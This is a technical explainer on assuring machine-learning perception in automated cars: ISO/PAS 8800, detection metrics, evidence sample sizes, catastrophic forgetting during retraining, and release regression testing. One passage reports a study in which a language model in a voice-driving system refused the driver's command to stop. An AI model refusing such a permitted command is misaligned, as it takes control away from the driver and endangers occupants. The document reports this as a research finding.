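Hawkins's second requirement is ambiguous. It says the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame", which somebody could read as permitting false detections in up to 99% of frames. The table gives the only sensible reading, but even under that reading, the component could report 18 false stop signs a minute at 30 frames a second. This rate is acceptable only if the decision-making software waits for the same result in several frames, so the team needs a matching requirement for that software.

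### What a mean average precision of 0.90 means

Developers cannot train a network directly against metres and miles, so Hawkins translates the three requirements into one machine learning metric, mean average precision. It is built from three simpler measures:

- Intersection over union compares the network's box with the human-drawn one. It is the area the boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not touch score 0. A test counts a detection as correct if the score is above a threshold, often 0.5.
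- Recall is the share of real signs that the network finds.
- Precision is the share of the network's detections that are real signs.

The network gives each box a confidence score. If developers accept boxes with lower scores, recall usually rises and precision falls. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and its mean is usually taken over all object classes. Hawkins's requirement of at least 0.90 applies specifically to stop signs, so good results on speed-limit signs cannot offset poor ones on stop signs.

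Hawkins notes that the team has to justify the 0.90 by showing that it satisfies all three original requirements, but the example doesn't include this calculation. A network can reach 0.90 and still fail a requirement. For example, if it finds 90% of the signs with no false detections and never finds the other 10%, its average precision is exactly 0.90. But it finds signs in only 90% of frames, and the detection requirement is 95%. The team therefore also has to report recall at the confidence threshold that the car will use.

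The overlap test also misses some location errors. For a sign 75 cm wide, an overlap threshold of 0.5 rejects any box that is more than 25 cm too far to one side, which is much stricter than the 1.2 m limit. But a sign at 80 m and the same sign at 81.2 m look almost identical to a camera, and their boxes overlap by about 97%. A network could therefore pass the test on every image while the system places signs several metres too near or too far. Hawkins asks the team to show that boxes which fail the overlap test also break the 1.2 m limit. For safety, the team needs to show the converse, that every sign placed more than 1.2 m from its true position fails the test. Overlap alone cannot show this, so the team has to measure distance errors separately.

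A second machine learning requirement extends the 0.90 to difficult conditions. It lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, which make 1,728 combinations. Some will not occur in practice, but it may still be hard to cover the rest with a test set.

### How much evidence a claim needs

The calculation behind the 600 foggy approaches works for any miss rate. To claim with 95% confidence that its network misses fewer than 1% of stop signs, a team needs to test it on 299 signs without a miss, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 5%. Dividing 3 by the miss rate gives a quick approximation, in this case 300.

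| Claimed miss rate, at 95% confidence | Independent samples needed with no misses |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 |

A test can still support the claim if it allows for misses, but it needs more samples. For the 1% claim, allowing one miss requires 473 samples, and allowing two requires 628. The team has to fix the number of allowed misses in advance. If it keeps adding samples until the result looks good enough, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

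Supporting the 1% claim separately for each of the 1,728 combinations of conditions would require more than 500,000 independent samples, about ten times the size of Hawkins's whole dataset. In practice, a team has to group conditions and test most heavily where the causal model predicts problems.

Vehicle-level targets are more demanding still. Suppose a car passes 100 stop signs per 1,000 miles and is allowed to miss one in 100,000 miles (both figures are made up). That allows one miss per 10,000 signs. To show that the car meets this target, the team needs nearly 30,000 approaches without a miss, or about 300,000 miles of driving. The team would have to repeat the test for a new version of the network.

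One way to reduce this burden is to use several sensors. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In one of its simplified examples, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the camera misses no pedestrians, the lidar misses one and the radar misses two. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that two or more miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, or 100 times as many.

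The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If heavy spray blinds the camera and the lidar together in one encounter in 10,000, the system fails about ten times as often as the calculation predicts, and a test of 1,000 encounters would probably not include any such case. Werling and colleagues describe independence as an assumption for a first analysis and address dependent performance in a separate step. Their figures are also best estimates, not 95% limits. For a sensor with no misses in 1,000 encounters, they estimate a miss rate of about 0.1%, but the team can claim with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 0.3%.

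### Why video frames do not count as samples

At 50 km/h, a car covers the last 80 m before a sign in 5.8 seconds, and a camera running at 30 frames a second takes about 173 frames in that time. A team could collect 299 clean frames from just two approaches. These frames are nearly identical because they show the same sign in the same light, and a branch that hides the sign in one frame probably hides it in the next.

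Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size, *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the total number of frames, *m* is the number of frames per approach and *ρ* is the correlation between frames from the same approach, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 173 frames per approach and a correlation of 0.5, 10,000 frames are equivalent to about 115 independent frames. That is too few to support the 1% claim, even if the network made no mistakes.

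This also affects what Hawkins's 95% requirement means. Compare two networks:

- Network A loses every sign in one frame out of 20, scattered along the approach. The software that tracks objects fills the gaps, and the car always stops.
- Network B finds 19 signs out of 20 in every frame and never sees the twentieth. The car drives through one junction in 20.

Both networks find signs in 95% of frames, so both pass if the team pools all its frames. Network B fails if the team applies the requirement to each approach separately. That reading is very strict, because at a constant speed it limits missed detections on any approach to a total of 4 m of travel. Hawkins does not say which reading applies, so an assessor should ask.

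Pooling also gives too much weight to easy frames, because a car waiting in a queue near the sign records thousands of them at close range. A network that misses the sign for the first half of an approach still scores more than 95% if the car then waits for a minute in view of the sign.

Burton's list of possible guarantees includes some remedies besides an average failure rate: a maximum number of successive errors, an equal spread of errors across classes of input, and calibrated confidence, which means that about 80% of boxes with a score of 0.8 should be correct. A better detection requirement for the stop-sign network might therefore be: "In at least 99% of approaches, the network finds the sign at 50 m or more and then never loses it for more than five frames in a row." Five frames correspond to about 2.3 m at 50 km/h. Each sample is now a whole approach, so the team needs 299 approaches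 without a failure. These should involve different signs on different days, since 299 approaches to one junction would mostly provide evidence about that junction.

### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether the network and the AI system around it meet their requirements. Validation checks whether the AI system does what the vehicle needs once engineers have installed it. (Machine learning developers also speak of a "validation dataset", which they use to compare candidate networks during development. It has nothing to do with validation in this sense.)

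According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires teams to test AI components alone and within the integrated system, and to give every component test a pass/fail criterion. It also calls for test cases derived with ISO 26262 methods, such as testing at the boundary of each range and guessing likely errors from experience. Verification must also provide confidence that the system has no unintended functions, which is hard to show for a network whose inner workings nobody can read.

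In Hawkins's fog test, the testers added increasing amounts of artificial haze to the images until the chosen network, Model 3b, fell below the pass mark, which gave a haze limit of 0.5. This figure is a setting in an image-processing tool that a car cannot measure directly. Engineers have to relate it to something measurable, such as visibility in metres through that particular camera, before the vehicle can slow down or switch off its automated mode at the right moment. They also have to relate it to the requirement's fog levels, which run from "none" to "high". If high fog is thicker than haze 0.5, Model 3b does not meet the requirement as written, and the team has to improve the network or narrow the operating domain.

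The test was meant to show that the network spots signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. A score of 0.90 cannot show this without a human score for comparison, and Hawkins gives none. The team could obtain one by showing drivers the same images, each for a fraction of a second.

Hawkins's example ends before validation. Validating the stop-sign function would mean running the network with the tracking and decision-making software and the brakes, and recording whether the car stops at the line. This can reveal faults that image tests cannot, such as a tracker that loses a sign when a lorry passes in front of it.

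### The assurance argument

The assurance argument connects all of this to the claim that the system is acceptably safe. Hawkins builds it in pieces, adding one after each phase of the work. Written out for the stop sign, the main line could be:

1. The car stops at stop signs in its operating domain.
2. It does so if the network meets the requirements for detection, false detection and location.
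3. The network meets them if its mean average precision is at least 0.90 in all listed conditions.
4. The test report shows that it is.

Most of the paperwork supports the fourth statement. The examples of recall and distance show that the third statement is the weakest, and it depends on reasoning that no test report contains. An assessor with limited time should start with the third statement.

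Many teams draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks a top-level goal into smaller goals and links them to evidence. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, point out that the notation shows an argument's structure but gives little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough. Teams sometimes draw the diagram only to document decisions they have already made. Chen and colleagues build on Assurance 2.0, a method that adds explicit counterarguments called defeaters. The team has to answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. For the fog claim, the defeaters might include "the haze is artificial" and "most of the frames come from 12 junctions".

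Burton argues that measuring the failure rate will typically not provide enough evidence, because the operating domain is too complex to sample fully. A team can add targeted tests for known insufficiencies and show how many of the remaining errors its measures catch during operation. If the resulting argument is still unconvincing, Burton proposes restricting what the system has to do, for example by allowing it on fewer roads.

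### Criticisms of ISO/PAS 8800

The variety and pace of AI are one good reason for the specification to set no numerical risk limits. Another is that network B, which drives through one junction in 20, would have met a universal requirement to find signs in 95% of frames. But without figures, it is hard for an assessor to compare two manufacturers. A future edition could leave the figures to each project but require every claim to state its unit (frame, approach or mile), confidence level and number of independent samples.

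Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for each component, such as error rates. They argue that nobody has done this for Level 3 and above. ISO 21448 suggests such a breakdown but is vague about how to do it. The problem is milder in driver assistance, because a driver can correct many failures and engineers can test the remaining risk on the road.

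Leaving the hazard analysis to vehicle-level standards is reasonable, provided somebody does it. Hawkins's example suggests that it can easily be omitted. The derivation starts from a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, but Hawkins gives no value for it, so a reader cannot check whether 95% of frames is strict enough. BMW's method fills this gap with simulation. Engineers measure the uncertainty in each part of the system, simulate hazardous scenarios many times with varying values, and find which uncertainties contribute most to the overall risk.

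Some components may never reach the ISO/PAS 8800 process if a team relies only on their ISO 26262 rating. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* describes a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The system mistakes a similar road next to the motorway for the motorway itself and offers hands-off driving, which the driver accepts. Under ISO 26262, the combination of moderate severity, low exposure and moderate controllability requires only ordinary quality management. ISO 21448 requires further analysis of the same event because somebody could be hurt and the driver might not be able to prevent it. Teams can close this gap without a new standard by running both analyses on every AI component.

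The paper then derives requirements for the component that decides whether the car is on a permitted road. Two of them show again why units matter. The component must be right at least 99% of the time, and it may make no more than one false classification in ten hours. If it produces five results a second, it produces 180,000 in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors. The second requirement is far stricter, unless a long run of wrong results is meant to count as one error.

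*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) argues that ISO/PAS 8800 is a poor fit for large language models. A carmaker that buys such a model from an AI company has little or no control over its training and cannot inspect the data, so it cannot trace an error back to its root cause, which is where the causal model begins. The specification also has only a few short sections on value alignment, meaning that a system behaves in line with human values and intentions.

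Feakins and colleagues gave 30 commands to each of four language models in Talk2Drive, an open-source system that turns spoken requests into driving commands. When the driver asked the car to stop, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help, while the other three models chose the stop command. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also the fastest, averaging 1.8 seconds from speech to action. A car at 50 km/h travels 25 m in that time. The slowest response, from Gemini 3 Flash Preview, took 105 seconds. The test was small, and newer models may choose better commands and respond faster, but the lack of access to training data is a more lasting problem.

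ISO says the specification focuses on the principles of well-understood machine learning, without the details of any particular method, so it was not meant to give full guidance on language models. Until more specific guidance exists, a carmaker could let a language model handle requests such as "drive more gently" within fixed limits, and connect "stop" to a simpler system that has no way to reject the command.

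### What SAE J3321 adds

In March 2026 the engineering association SAE International published J3321, *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles*, an information report without mandatory requirements. It is narrower than ISO/PAS 8800 because it covers only verification and validation, but broader because its methods are not limited to safety and also apply to AI outside the vehicle, including tools that label images, check data quality or calibrate control software.

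ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on confidence in development tools, but its scope excludes specific guidelines for tools that use AI. J3321 is therefore most useful for evidence about the AI tools used to produce other safety evidence. If an automatic labelling tool overlooks half-hidden signs, a network trained on its labels learns to ignore them, and testing on data labelled by the same tool will not reveal the error.

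J3321 also calls for additional verification when engineers use generative AI to produce code, test scenarios and benchmarks. It identifies the fundamental challenge as grounding, which is whether the generated material corresponds to the real world. Hawkins's developers used generative AI to add rain and glare to their images and checked random samples for realism. A person can confirm that rain looks right, but a network may respond to details that people do not notice. A stronger check is to compare the network's miss rate on a few hundred real rainy images with its miss rate on generated ones. If the rates differ clearly, the generated images cannot support a claim about how the network performs in rain.

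## Retraining without catastrophic forgetting

In the risk entry for the stop-sign network, engineers guard against forgetting only by mixing stored foggy images into every training batch. Other measures exist, and some need no stored images. The choice depends on how much old data the team still has, how much training it can do, and how a network loses an ability.

### How further training erases an ability

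When the new images show only night scenes, fog no longer counts towards the error that training reduces. A made-up network with two weights, *a* and *b*, illustrates the effect. Its error on foggy images is 10(*a* − 1)² + 0.1(*b* − 1)², and its error on night images is (*a* + *b* − 4)². The original training left both weights at 1, so the fog error is 0 and the night error is 4. Both weights affect the night error equally, so further training on night images raises them equally and stops when both reach 2. The night error is now 0, but the fog error is 10.1, 10 of which comes from the change in *a*. Leaving *a* at 1 and raising *b* to 3 would also have removed the night error, with a fog error of only 0.4, but training on night images alone does not favour that solution.

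Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen were among the first to observe catastrophic forgetting, in 1989, according to *CLAD* (Verwimp, Yang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for continual learning in driving. Continual learning is the study of how to add knowledge to a network without losing what it already has. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2016) gives the same explanation as the two-weight example. The network forgets task A because weights that matter for it change to suit task B. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed making those weights harder to change, a method they named elastic weight consolidation.

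### Backward transfer

The usual measure of forgetting is backward transfer, which comes from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. It is the average change in score on the earlier tasks, from just after the network learned each one to the end of the last training round. With *T* rounds, and *R*(*j*, *i*) as the score on task *i* after round *j*, the formula is:

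BWT = 1/(*T* − 1) × Σ [*R*(*T*, *i*) − *R*(*i*, *i*)], summed over *i* = 1 to *T* − 1

Suppose engineers train a network on day scenes, then rain, then night. It scores 0.95 on day scenes after the first round and 0.92 on rain after the second. After the night round, it scores 0.88 on day scenes and 0.90 on rain. The changes are −0.07 and −0.02. Backward transfer is their average, −0.045, and a negative value means the network has forgotten some of what it learned.

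Backward transfer averages the changes in score across earlier conditions, so it can hide a dangerous loss in one of them. If a network's scores rise by 0.01 in nine of ten earlier conditions and fall from 0.90 to 0.81 in the tenth, fog, its backward transfer is zero. If the scores measure the share of signs detected, the network now misses nearly twice as many signs in fog as before. A safety team should therefore report the change for every condition and set a limit on the worst one.

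The measure also uses accuracy during training as its reference point, so low accuracy at that stage improves the result, as Verwimp and colleagues note. A network that scored only 0.60 in rain after learning it and still scores 0.60 at the end has forgotten nothing by this measure. The driver cares instead about whether the new version is worse than the one already in the car.

### Retraining on all the data

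The most direct remedy is to train on the old and new images together, usually from scratch. The old conditions then count towards the training error again. Verwimp and colleagues object to the energy and time this takes as models grow. The team also has to keep every old image, with labels that follow the current labelling rules, for as long as it updates the network.

Even then, rare conditions have little influence on training. If 2% of the images are foggy, a change that raises the average error in fog by 0.10 and lowers it elsewhere by 0.01 lowers the total error, so training will not prevent it. Engineers can counter this by setting the share of foggy images in each batch or by giving those images more weight.

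Some teams, such as a carmaker adapting another company's vision-language model, have none of the old data. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text.

### Replaying stored examples

With replay, engineers keep a small sample of old images and mix it into the new training data. This takes much less computation than full retraining, but how well the network still handles fog depends on how good the stored foggy images are. Verwimp and colleagues warn that a network may just relearn the old classes from the stored images, in which case nothing prevents it from forgetting what those images don't show.

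Nobody has settled how to choose the sample. Entrants in the CLAD competition stored random images, the images the network was least certain about, or those with the most pedestrians, cyclists and tricycles. One team found that favouring images with many tricycles gave worse results than choosing at random. For a safety component, the risk descriptions are a sensible starting point because they list the conditions in which a loss of performance would hurt someone. Developers must keep their test recordings out of the store, or the fog test will only show that the network has memorised those recordings.

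On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, *A Unified and General Framework for Continual Learning* (2024) gives a backward transfer of −96.39 percentage points for further training alone. Replay with 500 stored images improved this to −45.35, and a stronger variant reached −22.38. These tests are harsher than most driving updates because each class of object appears in only one round of training, whereas cars and pedestrians appear in every batch of road images.

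A related method, distillation, penalises the new network during training when its outputs differ from the old network's on the same images. This can preserve abilities that no label describes, but it also preserves the old network's mistakes.

### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty to the error on the new data:

*L*(*θ*) = *L*ₙₑw(*θ*) + (*λ*/2) × Σ *F*ᵢ(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ᵢ\*)²

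Here *θ*ᵢ is the current value of weight *i*, and *θ*ᵢ\* is its value before the update. *F*ᵢ estimates how strongly the old task depends on that weight, and *λ* sets the strength of the whole penalty. Aich (2021) sets out the theory behind the formula in *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)*.

In the two-weight example, *F* is 20 for *a* and 0.2 for *b*. With *λ* at 1, training on night images ends with *a* at about 1.02 and *b* at about 2.80. The fog error is 0.33 instead of 10.1, and the night error is 0.03 instead of 0. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off when they replicated the method on altered images of handwritten digits. The method caused much less forgetting than plain training, but the model learned the new tasks slightly less well.

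The method stores two numbers per weight and no images, which helps when a contract or privacy law prevents the team from keeping the old data. The penalty matches the old error exactly in the example because the fog error is quadratic, but in a real network it is only an approximation. The approximation gets worse as the weights move away from their old values, so a large update can increase the old error in ways the penalty does not capture.

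Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's own method stores examples and blocks weight changes that would raise the error on them. It performed significantly better than elastic weight consolidation in their tests and needed less computation. A third approach, gradient projection, removes the part of each weight change that would affect the network's response to earlier inputs.

### Freezing the network and adding modules

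Engineers can also freeze most or all of the old weights and train only a small addition. One option is an adapter, a small extra layer inside the network. Another is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a compact correction to the existing weights. Both take little compute to train, and removing the addition restores the old network exactly.

While the addition is in place, however, every image passes through it, including the foggy ones, so frozen weights do not guarantee unchanged behaviour. Ullrich and colleagues' reason for discarding old test results was that further training changes the weights. The results still need replacing when a supplier freezes its weights, because the car acts on the combined output.

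Separate modules avoid this if each one runs only in the conditions engineers trained it for. *CLAP* (2026) applies this approach to end-to-end driving, where one model plans a path from camera images. It keeps three such models frozen and gives each one learned prompts for particular stretches of road. In the published examples, the corrected models stop more accurately at a stop sign and steer around construction cones that the originals would have hit. The corrections have no effect at a junction without a trained prompt.

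Modules for weather are harder to manage because the car has to select which one to use. If it treats fog at night as ordinary night, it runs the wrong module. The team has to test each module, the selection between them, and the cases where two conditions overlap.

### Early driving experiments

Most early research on forgetting used artificial sequences of training data, such as two kinds of object followed by two others. Verwimp and colleagues instead built the CLAD benchmark from dashcam images taken in Chinese cities, and ran it as a competition in 2021.

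The first part was a stream of 22,249 cut-out objects in the order a car passed them over three days and nights. A network had to sort them into six classes, and the organisers tested it at every change between day and night. With plain further training, the network reached an average class accuracy of 36.8%. Replay with 1,000 stored objects raised this to 53.5%, and the best entry, which also used replay, reached 68.6%.

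The second part was closer to what a sign detector does. The network learned to find objects in clear city streets by day, then on motorways, at night and in rain. Further training without any method to prevent forgetting gave a mean average precision of 59.8 out of 100. The winner reached 74.7, but the third-placed entry reached 59.0, so using such a method can be worse than using none. The winner combined distillation with 250 stored images, but much of its advantage came from using a transformer, a newer type of network, which cut forgetting from 14.3 points to 1.7. The rain test had 59 images, too few to support a safety claim about rain.

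Other researchers have studied forgetting in networks that predict where road users will go, rather than in perception. In *H2C*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) replayed selected samples to a prediction network, which reduced forgetting by 22.71% on average but left most of it in place. Their method does not need anyone to signal when conditions have changed, which suits road data because dusk and drizzle arrive gradually.

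### Updating a planner that already works

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, asked whether an updated planner beats the version in service, which backward transfer does not measure. They used two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, which are networks that choose the car's path from a list of nearby objects. PlanTF had room for improvement, while Diffusion Planner was already good. They trained each further on real driving logs, divided into seven groups of scenarios, one group after another.

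The study compared four methods: training all the weights, training adapters only, adapters with replay, and adapters with gradient projection. Each method ran twice in one order, with different random seeds, and once in the reverse order. There were 24 runs in total. The table gives scores from a simulation in which the car follows the planner's decisions. The best possible score is 1.

| Version | PlanTF, main order | PlanTF, reverse order | Diffusion Planner, main order | Diffusion Planner, reverse order |
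|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 0.528 | 0.528 | 0.823 | 0.823 |
| All weights | 0.258 | 0.364 | 0.538 | 0.679 |
| Adapters | 0.378 | 0.454 | 0.318 | 0.776 |
| Adapters and replay | 0.454 | 0.482 | 0.828 | 0.786 |
| Adapters and projection | 0.406 | 0.510 | 0.832 | 0.821 |

No method measurably improved on the original planner. The two small gains in the table are well within the uncertainty of a test with 56 scenarios. When Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on 630 scenarios for the main-order runs, every updated version scored below the original.

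Freezing most of the weights was unreliable on its own. The adapters made up only 0.61% of Diffusion Planner's weights, yet training only them in the main order did more harm than training everything. One group of scenarios, labelled "stationary", caused most of the damage. The harm remained in the final version if this group came last, but the next round largely repaired it if the group came earlier. A carmaker that released a version after every round would have put the damaged one on the road in either case, so a good final score is poor evidence of how earlier versions performed.

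Replay prevented nearly all of this damage when the stationary group came last. It stored 512 samples from each finished group and required processing 19% more training examples. It could not help when the stationary group came first, because no samples had been stored yet. Li and colleagues kept no data from the planner's original training, though a manufacturer normally could.

The experiment also shows that backward transfer can be misleading. Across the 12 PlanTF runs, the score fell by 0.135 compared with the original planner, but backward transfer averaged −0.007, or practically no forgetting. Backward transfer measures only the changes after the planner finishes learning each group, and most of the loss had already occurred by then. After their own training round, the earlier groups lost 116 passes and gained 117, so individual scenarios changed a lot even while the average stayed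 flat.

Many teams use an easier test, which compares a planner's path with the one a human driver took, without letting the planner control the simulated car. This test would also have missed the problem. Six of the 12 updated PlanTF versions beat the original on it, although all 12 did worse than the original when they controlled the car.

Training on all seven groups together recovered much of the loss. PlanTF with all weights trained reached 0.480 instead of 0.258, and Diffusion Planner with adapters reached 0.822 instead of 0.318. Neither scored higher than its original, so forgetting between rounds was only part of the problem. The training recipe may also have contributed, since Li and colleagues used fixed settings and always kept the last version of each round. A manufacturer would try many candidates and discard the bad ones, if its tests could identify them.

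### Vision-language driving models

Carmakers and researchers are interested in vision-language models because their training data covers far more of the world than any driving dataset. Further training on road data can erase that advantage. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving model that overlooked kerbs and rocks its base model had recognised, and then planned unsafe paths.

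To measure the loss, they ranked driving scenes by how rare their contents were and checked the rarest by hand, which left 1,000 test images. Each model had to name the objects that mattered. A language model judged the answers, giving 1 point for an object clearly perceived, half a point for a vague mention and 0 for a miss. Knowledge retention is the adapted model's average score divided by the original's. The table shows the results for one small model, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, after training on driving data.

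| Version | Object score (%) | Traffic question score | Knowledge retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8 | 28.7 | |
| All weights trained | 23.6 | 35.4 | 64.3% |
| LoRA | 23.8 | 22.3 | 64.6% |
| Frozen model with routed modules and learned prompts | 29.0 | 41.0 | 79.0% |

The modular version was the best of the three adapted models on both tests, but it still detected fewer unusual objects than the original model did before driving training. A team that looked only at the traffic questions would have seen a large improvement and missed this loss. The original model's score of 36.8% was already poor, so even perfect retention would not have made the adapted model safe.

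LoRA barely reduced forgetting here, which conflicts with work on robots. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that LoRA substantially reduces forgetting, in earlier studies and in its own experiments. The difference may come from the tests. Mao and colleagues deliberately chose rare objects, and a model could lose its ability to handle these while keeping its general abilities. Until somebody resolves the conflict, a supplier's statement that it "only used LoRA" is no evidence that a model has kept its old abilities.

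Mixing in old kinds of data can also fail to prevent forgetting. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), training on robot movements reduced one model's score on an object recognition test from 88.87% to 0.04%, and adding general image questions in equal proportion did not prevent the loss. The test uses yes-or-no questions, on which guessing should score about half, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected form. It may have kept more of its visual knowledge than the score reflects, but a car that depends on those answers still couldn't use them.

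Mao and colleagues also found that models trained on varied driving data kept more knowledge than those trained on data from a single source. The published models they compared differ in base model and training method, so that comparison cannot isolate the effect of variety, but they report the same pattern for datasets of equal size.

### Choosing a method for the stop-sign network

Hawkins's developers had about 52,000 images, few enough to make full retraining practical. For the night update, they could go back to the truck network they started from and train it on all the old and new images together, with a fixed share of fog images in every batch. This would protect the abilities they trained into the network themselves, but not those that came from the truck network's original training data, unless they can obtain some of that data too.

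If the dataset grows too large for this, replay is the next choice, because it did well in both CLAD and ContinualDrive and an assessor can inspect the stored images. A weight penalty makes more sense for a team that has lost access to the old data. Whatever the method, the evidence has to come from testing the finished network in fog, because each has failed in some experiment or relies on an approximation.

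### Learning inside the vehicle

In all these experiments, the developers retrained the network before anyone used it. A car could in principle update its network's weights while driving. *AR-TTA* (2023) tested this on objects cut out of CLAD's images. The network trained on the first image sequence, then kept adapting as it classified 17,092 images from the other five.

Retraining a network in the car raises problems that retraining at the manufacturer avoids. Nobody labels the images on the road, so if the network misses a stop sign, it gets no correction, and further training may even reinforce the mistake. The changed network also controls the brakes without being tested first. After a month, 100,000 cars could contain 100,000 slightly different networks, none identical to the one in the safety case.

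Computing power is also scarcer in a car than in a data centre. In tests on CLAD, *Energy-Efficient Continual Learning for Autonomous Driving* found that combining several methods reduced forgetting further, but the small gain in accuracy did not justify the extra energy. Simple replay offered the best trade-off between accuracy and energy use.

Manufacturers seldom publish how they train their networks, so there is little public evidence about production cars. There appears to be no documented case of a production car whose sign or pedestrian detector changes its own weights on the road. Cars do adjust simpler settings, such as the fuel mixture, within limits that engineers test in advance. Manufacturers normally seem to retrain driving networks themselves, using data from the cars. It is unclear how often they retrain from scratch. Verwimp and colleagues describe engineers doing so after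 each batch of failure reports, but they offer this as an illustration and don't cite any company's practice.

The update steps in ISO/PAS 8800 also fit retraining by the manufacturer, because a car that learned on its own would skip re-validation and re-approval. A separate clause covers continual, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, and the ISO draft of August 2024 lists "AI model modification" and "Transfer learning" in an annex of optional measures. Forgetting does not appear in any of the headings, so an assessor should ask to see the fog test.

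WP.29's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) addresses changes to AI functions more directly, recommending that AI software updates not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. This does not ban learning inside the vehicle, but it would be hard to follow there because the car would have to detect when its own changes had become significant. Manufacturers face a milder version of this difficulty, since a team that meant only to improve night driving cannot know whether it has also changed how the car behaves in fog without testing for it.

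In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a different approach to the UN's AI group. According to GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers would run an AI management system that covers data, development, testing, change control and monitoring, and model updates would not need re-approval. This would let a manufacturer correct a dangerous weakness quickly. But the authority would audit the process and might never examine a particular update, so the manufacturer's own tests would have to catch a network that performs worse in fog after retraining.

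## Releasing an update without regression

The stop-sign network that engineers retrained on night images is now a release candidate, a version the team will ship unless tests reveal a reason not to. Before it reaches the fleet, it must pass a series of checks, often called release gates. The early gates take little effort but catch only the problems that somebody thought to look for. Later gates can also reveal unexpected problems, but they take more effort and sometimes put people on the road at risk.

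| Gate | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Impact analysis | Parts of the vehicle that depend on the changed network | Which images the network now handles differently |
| Fixed regression tests | Recorded cases that only the new version gets wrong | Situations nobody recorded |
| Slice tests | A loss in one condition that the average hides | Conditions nobody defined as a slice |
| Simulation replay | Errors that appear once the car acts on the network's output | Errors that depend on details the simulator gets wrong |
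| Trial running without control | Unfamiliar scenes and faults in the real hardware | The consequences of the new version's own driving |
| Staged release | Failures in real use, while few cars have the update | Failures too rare for a small group of cars to show |
| Rollback | Nothing new, but it limits the harm | Harm done before anyone notices the failure |

### Impact analysis

Engineers begin by listing everything that differs between the two versions, including the weights, the training images, the labelling rules, the pre-processing and the software that converts the network for the car's chip. They then trace how each difference affects the functions that use the network's output. For example, the tracking software might ignore any box with a confidence score below 0.5, a threshold tuned to the old network. If the new network finds the same signs but scores them 0.1 lower, the tracking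 software will ignore any sign that the old network scored between 0.5 and 0.6.

In ordinary software, this analysis also shows a team what it can leave untested, because code that never uses the changed lines should behave as before. It can't do this for changes inside a network, because engineers can work out which functions receive the network's output but not which images now produce a different output.

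The problem is worst in end-to-end driving systems. In October 2026, Japan asked the UN's experts to consider whether such systems need their own requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's concerns included the difficulty of inspecting and reproducing the model's decisions. An impact analysis of an update to such a system can conclude little more than that any driving behaviour may have changed.

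### Counting the losses

A fixed regression test runs the old and new versions of the network on the same recordings, with the same labels and scoring rules. If labellers have corrected mistakes since the last release, the team has to rescore the old version too, or the corrections will look like changes in the network. The team should add every known failure on the road to the test set. It should not use the set to choose between candidates, because the highest-scoring of 20 equally good candidates will look better than it is.

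The negative flip rate is the share of cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong:

negative flip rate = (old right and new wrong) / (all test cases)

Suppose a team tests both versions on 10,000 frames that each contain a stop sign.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Old version wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
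| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The new version corrects 300 of the old version's errors but fails on 200 frames that the old version handled correctly, so the negative flip rate is 2%. Those 200 frames are half of the new version's 400 errors. The negative flip rate can't be calculated from the two accuracy figures, 95% and 96%, because they would be the same if the new version had failed on anywhere from 0 to 400 such frames, a rate of 0 to 4%.

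Some flips are unavoidable, because two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points also disagree on some images. A team can measure this by training the old version a second time and counting the flips between the two copies. If the copies differ on 1.8% of images, a flip rate of 2% between the old version and the update is not unusual, but the team still has to check where the flips occur.

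### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, checks whether gains and losses differ by more than chance would explain. It ignores the frames on which both versions are right or both are wrong:

statistic = (gains − losses)² / (gains + losses)

If each changed frame were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in about 5% of tests. Here it is (300 − 200)² / 500 = 20, and a value this high would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tests. If the frames are independent, the new version is better on average.

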